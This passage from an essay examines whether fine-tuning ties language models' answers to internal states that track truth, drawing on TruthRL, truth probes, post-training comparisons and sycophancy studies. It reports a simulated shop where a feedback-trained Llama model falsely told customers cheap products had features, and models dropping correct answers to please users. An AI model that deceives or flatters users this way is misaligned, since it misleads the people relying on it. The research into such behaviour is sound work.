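| Rewarded only for correct answers | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| TruthRL | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

TruthRL more than halved the share of wrong answers. About two-thirds of the reduction came from the model declining to answer more often, and the rest from more correct answers. When the model had no documents to consult, wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, but correct ones also fell slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%. In that test, the model had learned to decline mostly when it would have been wrong, but it did not answer more questions correctly.

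TruthRL's model didn't simply become overcautious. On difficult questions that almost no method could answer, it declined 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%, while some other models were wrong nearly every time. It also made far fewer errors on three benchmarks it hadn't trained on. The human feedback method's improvement carried over to those benchmarks less reliably. Without documents, the method reduced wrong answers on CRAG but increased them on the other three, from 49.2% to 60.8% on one. This might happen if the model had learned what earns approval on one kind of question, or if it had merely fitted its training questions too closely.

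Even with these rewards, the target can differ from the truth. People write the reference answers, so wherever the references share a mistake, "what the reference says" will fit the rewards better than "what is true". A language model also often judges whether an answer matches the reference. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, notes that language models may occasionally mark a wrong bluff as correct when grading. Wei and colleagues tested for this by having three different models grade the CRAG answers. Correct answers exceeded wrong ones by 35.6 to 39.7 percentage points, depending on the grader, so the improvement doesn't come from one grader's quirks, though it could still include errors that all three share.

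For arithmetic and formal proofs, this gap almost disappears, because a well-made checker accepts an answer exactly when it is correct, in new cases as well as old ones. The fine-tuning argument can then start from the checker without assuming anything about raters, and premise 4 becomes easy to defend for the questions the checker covers.

### How sure a model should be before it answers

The size of the penalty for a wrong answer determines how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose it gets 1 point for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, and that its answer has a probability *p* of being right. Its expected score if it answers is

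$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times (-3) = 4p - 3$$

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the average score for answering is above 0 only when *p*, the chance of being right, is more than 0.75. In general, a penalty of *k* points makes answering worthwhile when *p* is above *k*/(*k* + 1), so TruthRL's penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%. An answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.2 points on average under TruthRL's rule, but −0.6 when the penalty is 3. With no penalty, guessing is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right.

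*Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends stating such a threshold in the instructions for each question, so that a model can adjust how cautiously it answers. (The paper pairs a penalty of 2 with a 75% threshold, but by this arithmetic the threshold should be 67%.) Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a mistake might do, but that varies with the question and the user. The recommendation is for tests of finished models, including well-known tests that give no credit for "I don't know", but the same calculation applies to a training reward.

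Penalties for wrong answers also bring the model's situation closer to that of someone forming a belief. Owens's quiz contestant should guess at the world's population because a wrong guess carries no penalty, and her guess isn't a belief. If the penalty were large, she should answer only if she had good evidence. This removes one reason to think that training on answers can produce only guesses. It doesn't show that the model's answers express beliefs, since a contestant who is 76% sure may also answer just for the points.

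More recent work trains models to express or reason about their uncertainty, not only to choose between answering and declining. Wei and colleagues cite two examples from 2026, *Rewarding Doubt* and *Beyond Binary Rewards*. One suitable penalty is the Brier score of the model's stated confidence in its answer. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30. The average penalty is lowest when the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

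All these rules depend on a grader who can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose human raters apply the rule with the penalty of 3 and mistake 60% of false answers for true ones. An answer with a 50% chance of being true then has an 80% chance of approval, because raters will accept it if it is true (50%) or if it is false and fools them (0.5 × 60% = 30%). The model's expected score for answering is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, so it should answer, even though the rule was meant to make it answer only when it was more than 75% sure.

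## What fine-tuning does to the internal states that track truth

Researchers can't tell from the answer "Canberra" alone whether a model relied on a state that tracks Australia's capital or on one that tracks what raters will accept. But they can examine the activations behind an answer and change them to see the effect.

### Reading truth from activations

To build a probe for truth, researchers start with statements they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They feed each one to the model and record the vector for its last token at some layer, since only that position has received information from the whole statement. They then train the probe to tell true statements from false ones using only these vectors.

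In the simplest method, researchers subtract the average vector for the false statements from the average vector for the true ones, and call the difference a truth direction. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The difference would be (2, 0), so the probe would score statements by the first number alone, with a higher number indicating truth.

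A probe can sort statements correctly without having found a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees. Accuracy requires the state to mark mostly true statements as true on subjects where the model should be able to answer correctly. Coherence requires the labels to be consistent, so a model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change its label. Uniformity requires the same way of reading the state to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use requires the model to rely on the state when it generates text.

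Many properties other than truth can pass the first two tests. If every true statement in a collection is also widely believed, a probe that detects "widely believed" will score as well as one that detects "true". Its outputs can also be coherent, because a claim and its negation are seldom both widely believed.

Whether a model uses an internal state matters most for the fine-tuning argument, because training is supposed to select states that contribute to truthful answers. If a state doesn't influence the answers, rewards can't select for it. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the difference between containing information and using it with an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. His nephew can make excellent forecasts by reversing whatever the uncle predicts. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, since he buys shares based on his own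 predictions. A probe might likewise extract accurate verdicts that don't affect what the model writes.

Researchers test whether a model uses an internal state by changing that state and observing the model's behaviour. Suppose a user says that it's raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood, a model that uses this state should become less likely to recommend the umbrella. This prediction is less certain than one about a state that tracks grammar, because a belief's effect on behaviour depends on the system's other goals.

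### Probes that stumbled over "not"

The first truth probes worked less well than they seemed to. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt two of them for Meta's LLaMA 30b. One, from Azaria and Mitchell, is a small neural network trained on labelled statements. Using the model's last layer, and trained only on statements about other subjects, it correctly classified 82.6% of statements about scientific facts. Its accuracy fell to 40.8% when Levinstein and Herrmann negated the statements, producing sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

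That is worse than guessing. A probe that detected truth would reverse its classification when someone added "not" to a statement, but this one evidently often didn't. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 52.6%.

The other method, from Burns and colleagues, uses no labels. It gives the probe a statement and its negation, and trains it to output two probabilities, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, that keep the following loss low:

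$$(1 - p^{+} - p^{-})^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises hedging. A pair of 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of only 0.0001. But the loss is the same whichever sentence in a pair gets the higher probability. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, the probes had low losses but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, when the lowest possible score was 50%. On the last layer, they had learned to spot the word "not", and gave sentences without a negation 0.968 on average and sentences with one 0.035.

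### Later probes

Researchers have since overcome the problem with negation, at least for simple statements. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six openly available base models and their fine-tuned versions on true and false statements, some of them negated. In every model, probes distinguished true statements from false ones perfectly or almost perfectly. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that a simple linear classifier separated true statements from false versions of them with more than 95% accuracy at all the middle and last layers of Llama 3 8B.

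Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of uniformity in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They collected statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a fictional world ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") or by common ethical standards. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind of truth scored above 0.95 on that kind and generalised well to the other four.

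In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, however, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual questions and in later layers for reasoning. Even a simple instruction to judge whether a statement is correct considerably changed both the directions and how well probes generalised.

The internal state that tracks truth most uniformly across subjects may not be the one that produces a model's answers. Ying and colleagues found a general direction that worked across all their material and narrower ones for particular subjects. Pushing the model's activations along the narrower directions made it more confident in correct answers, while pushing them along the general one made it slightly worse. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model could track truth piecemeal, and would then have beliefs in some sense without a single belief-like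 representation. That would be enough for Hofweber and his co-authors, whose argument requires only that training select some internal states because they lead to true answers.

### The same model before and after

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a version another developer had fine-tuned on example answers, and the finished model. The second version is therefore not an earlier stage of the third. All three had very similar truth directions. A probe built from the base model also worked on the finished model, and its accuracy there differed by less than 4 percentage points from that of a probe built for the finished model. Results for Mistral 7B were similar.

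The method can detect changes, so this stability isn't just a sign that it misses them. Du and colleagues found that fine-tuning greatly changed the direction that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. Removing the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left them at 95%.

They then measured how much the model uses the truth direction by pushing activations along it to make the model call false statements true, and true statements false. Their score is the share of the possible change that the push achieves. For example, suppose the model's probability of answering "TRUE" minus its probability of answering "FALSE" is −0.8 for a false statement. This difference can rise by at most 1.8, to 1. If the push raises it to 0.64, the rise is 1.44 and the score is 1.44/1.8, or 0.8.

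| Subject of the statements | Base model | Trained on example answers | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Spanish–English translation | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Inventors | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Classes of animals | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Symbols of elements | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| General facts | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 with the base model's direction, 0.62 with its own |

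With each model's own direction, the average score was 0.74 for the base model, 0.80 after training on example answers and 0.76 for the finished model. The answers therefore depended on the truth direction about as much after fine-tuning as before. The comparison is rough because the size of the push depends on how far apart true and false statements lie in each model.

The result is a problem for the view that fine-tuning makes truth determine a model's answers. But the statements are simple, and the task is only to say whether they are true. If a base model already uses its truth-tracking state for this task, fine-tuning has little to change.

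The negated statements in Laubrock's study are more revealing because several base models answered badly about them, even though probes could detect the truth in their activations. Fine-tuning corrected the answers. To locate the change, Laubrock swapped internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions of four models. By the middle layers, the change was in the positions after the statement, where the model forms its answer. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models.

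This comes close to what Dretske calls recruitment, in which learning gives an existing state influence over behavior because of what it indicates. The information was already in the base model, and fine-tuning connected it to the answer. But Laubrock's comparison covers fine-tuning as a whole, so we can't attribute the change to human ratings.

Fine-tuning can also weaken the connection between a model's internal states and its answers. Laubrock asked the same kinds of model whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes of the models' internal states distinguished human from AI texts well, but the models' answers didn't, and fine-tuning made the answers worse on average. In the two models whose developers had released intermediate versions, the change came from training on example answers.

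In a further experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 labelled judgements about news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model became better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but its answers about chat messages were reversed. Although every added label was correct, the training tied the model's answers to something that correlated positively with truth in one kind of text and negatively in another. A developer with perfectly accurate raters could have the same problem on questions the ratings didn't cover.

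### Indifference to truth

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT, which was built to produce convincing text, is a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense, meaning that it is indifferent to truth. They call speech "soft" bullshit if the speaker is merely indifferent to truth, and "hard" bullshit if it also misleads the audience about the speaker's aims. They claim that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

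A human bullshitter usually has beliefs but ignores them when speaking. A language model could likewise have internal states that track the truth and still answer without regard for it, so calling ChatGPT a bullshitter doesn't settle whether it has such states.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, try to measure the gap between what a model believes and what it claims. For each statement, they ask the model a multiple-choice question and take the probability that it gives to "true" as its internal belief, *p*. They then record whether the model claims in conversation that the statement is true (*y* = 1) or false (*y* = 0). The Bullshit Index is

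$$BI = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where *r* is the correlation between belief and claim. Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims the opposite each time, the correlation is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01, because a consistent liar isn't indifferent. If it claims that the first and last are true, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1.

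Liang and colleagues applied the index to a simulated shop. A customer sees the prices of three products and asks an assistant about a feature, such as whether a television has an OLED screen. The assistant has a table of features that the customer can't see. The index rose by 0.285 in Llama models after human feedback training aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

When the table showed that the cheapest product lacked the feature, Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before this training and 67.9% afterwards. When the table didn't show whether the product had the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Other answers misled customers without stating a falsehood, by mentioning a product's strengths and leaving out what mattered. These answers became almost twice as harmful to customers' decisions after training.

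Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than it had become confused about it. Their evidence is that the model's multiple-choice answers changed less than its claims did. But multiple-choice answers are also outputs that fine-tuning could affect. A probe of the model's activations would be better evidence of what it represents.

The index can also rise when a model is not completely indifferent to the truth. If the earlier model with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 claims that every statement except the last is true, its index is 0.35, although it still does not assert the statement it finds least likely. A salesman with a strong bias toward saying "yes" might get a similar score while keeping careful track of the facts.

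The index also depends on which cases are tested. On another set of questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o 0.987, close to total indifference. (The correlations printed beside these scores are ten times larger than the scores imply, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) Those tests included only cases where the assistant had been told something bad about what it was selling. If a model's beliefs were much the same in every case, there would be little variation in belief for its claims to track, and the index would be high even for a fairly honest model.

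### Training on what the model already represents

If human feedback can weaken the connection between a model's internal states and its claims, other training might strengthen it. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested one way to do this on three models of about 7 billion weights, which wrote biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms.

The obvious way to make a model more factual is to train it on accurate text, and one group of models learned from Wikipedia passages. Other models learned from text that they had written themselves, after the researchers had split it into single claims and removed the doubtful ones. In one version, a program removed claims that the Wikipedia article didn't support. In the other, a probe removed claims that the model's own activations marked as false. The table gives the percentage of claims in new biographies that were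 correct:

| Training data | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6 | 25.5 |
| Wikipedia passages | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Model's own text, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5 | 57.8 |
| Model's own text, checked by a probe | 76.6 | 62.1 |

The last method worked best even though its training text contained more errors than text checked against Wikipedia. Part of its gain over the untrained models came from making fewer claims. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 10, and it declined to write one 29% of the time. But the Wikipedia-trained version wrote equally short biographies and declined almost as often, so brevity doesn't explain why the last method did better.

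A plausible explanation is that accurate text teaches a model to assert things whether or not it has any internal state that supports them. Similarly, someone who memorises a correct answer about an obscure poet may learn mainly to sound sure about obscure poets. By contrast, training on claims that a probe accepts rewards the model for asserting what it already represents as true. True text may therefore be a poor way to connect a model's assertions to its internal states, which is a possible problem for Hofweber and his co-authors' suggestion that text chosen for its truth could give a model beliefs.

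The study is only indirect evidence about whether the models use the states that the probes read, because the researchers measured the accuracy of what the models wrote and didn't check whether it had come to depend more on those states. The training involved no raters, but it still relied on outside judgement because the probes learned from labels based on Wikipedia.

### Inside a sycophantic answer

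Cases where a model abandons a correct answer to agree with a user are a natural place to look for an internal state that tracks truth but no longer influences the model's answer. Ying and colleagues asked models science and mathematics questions, first without any context and then with an invented user biography. In the biography, the user might claim a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley and say which answer they thought was right. The researchers counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie.

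Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements were poor at detecting these lies, and fine-tuning made them worse. They scored 0.74 on the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but only 0.62 on the fine-tuned 70B and 0.59 on the fine-tuned 8B, not far above chance. A probe trained on the sycophantic answers themselves did very well, so the fine-tuned models' activations did change when they gave in to the user, but in a different direction from the one for ordinary falsehood.

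Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why fine-tuned models are sycophantic. If a model doesn't internally represent the false things it says to please a user as false, whatever discourages it from ordinary falsehoods won't discourage these. This is a hypothesis, and showing that the separation makes models more sycophantic would require an intervention. Tests of other models have found that much of their sycophancy was present before any fine-tuning.

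A more charitable reading of these answers is that the model may be treating the user's claim as evidence, much as a person might reasonably change her mind on hearing that a Berkeley mathematician disagrees with her. Its truth-tracking state would then mark the new answer as true, and an ordinary probe would correctly find no lie. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes telling the two readings apart by varying whether the user will see the answer. A model that goes along with the user only for approval should behave differently when the user can't see what it says, whereas a model that has taken the user's claim as evidence has no reason to.

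*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) examines how a user's incorrect opinion affects Llama 3.1 8B Instruct layer by layer. At each layer, the researchers measured how far the model leaned toward the correct answer and toward the user's incorrect one. The user's opinion became dominant at around layer 19 of 32. When the user had given an opinion, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer, so it didn't settle on that answer and then drop it, contrary to what the paper's title suggests. The researchers measured which answer the model was about to give, so the model could still have an internal state that represents the relevant fact but has little effect.

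*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared how models give in to users on factual questions and on matters of opinion. The internal representations of the two had much in common in Gemma 3 12B but were more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B. Evidence that a truth-tracking state survives a user's disagreement in one model may therefore not apply to another.

### Recruited, overridden or redirected

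The best result for the fine-tuning argument would be that training leaves a truth-tracking state unchanged but makes the model's answers depend on it more. The state could have existed before training, because using it in this way could give it the new function of leading to true answers. The corrected answers about negated statements are the clearest evidence that this happens, but the steady scores for simple facts suggest that it doesn't happen everywhere.

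The state might instead remain accurate while something else determines the answer. For example, the shop assistant's activations could still represent that the television has no OLED screen when it tells the customer otherwise. Premise 5 then gives the state no new standard of correctness, because training rewarded answers that didn't depend on it. The state might still be a belief if belief depends only on a state's present role, provided that it guides the model in other ways. It might also have acquired truth as its standard in pre-training, though Hofweber and his co-authors can't say so without giving up premise 3. If the state is a belief for either reason, the model would be dishonest in the ordinary sense of saying what it doesn't believe.

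A state that the model overrides on some questions could still acquire a function from its use on others. For example, a model might use the state to answer customers' questions about screen sizes, where honesty earns good ratings, and ignore it only when the truth would lose a sale. Whether training has recruited the state would then depend on how its influence changed across all these questions, so testing only one kind wouldn't be enough to tell.

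The argument would be weakened most if fine-tuning changed the state itself, so that it now tracked what people will approve of. Suppose a state used to register whether a dose of painkiller is safe, but after fine-tuning it registers whether the user would like to hear that the dose is safe. When it leads the model to approve a dangerous dose, it is doing what training selected it to do. A probe might still find a stable direction, and an intervention might still show that the model uses it, so researchers could mistake it for a state that tracks truth.

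Comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning can't rule out that the truth direction tracks general acceptance instead of truth, because the simple facts they use, such as which country a city is in, are also generally accepted. The direction could even have tracked general acceptance since pre-training.

In one test, Ying and colleagues separated truth from expectation by telling the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, so that the user expected false statements. A probe that tracked truth should still have separated the true statements from the false ones, and a probe that tracked the user's expectations should have separated them in reverse. Ordinary truth probes scored about 0.55, which means they barely separated them. The role-play instruction may have disturbed whatever the probes normally detect.

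Popular misconceptions would make a better test, since they are false and many raters accept them. Researchers could compare a model just before and just after human feedback training, and find a direction in its internal states that marks "breaking a mirror brings no bad luck" and other unpopular truths as true. If the ratings had made the model rely more on that direction when answering, pushing its states along the direction toward falsehood would change the later model's answers more than the earlier one's. If the ratings had changed what the direction tracks, it would begin to mark the misconceptions as true wherever raters tend to believe them.
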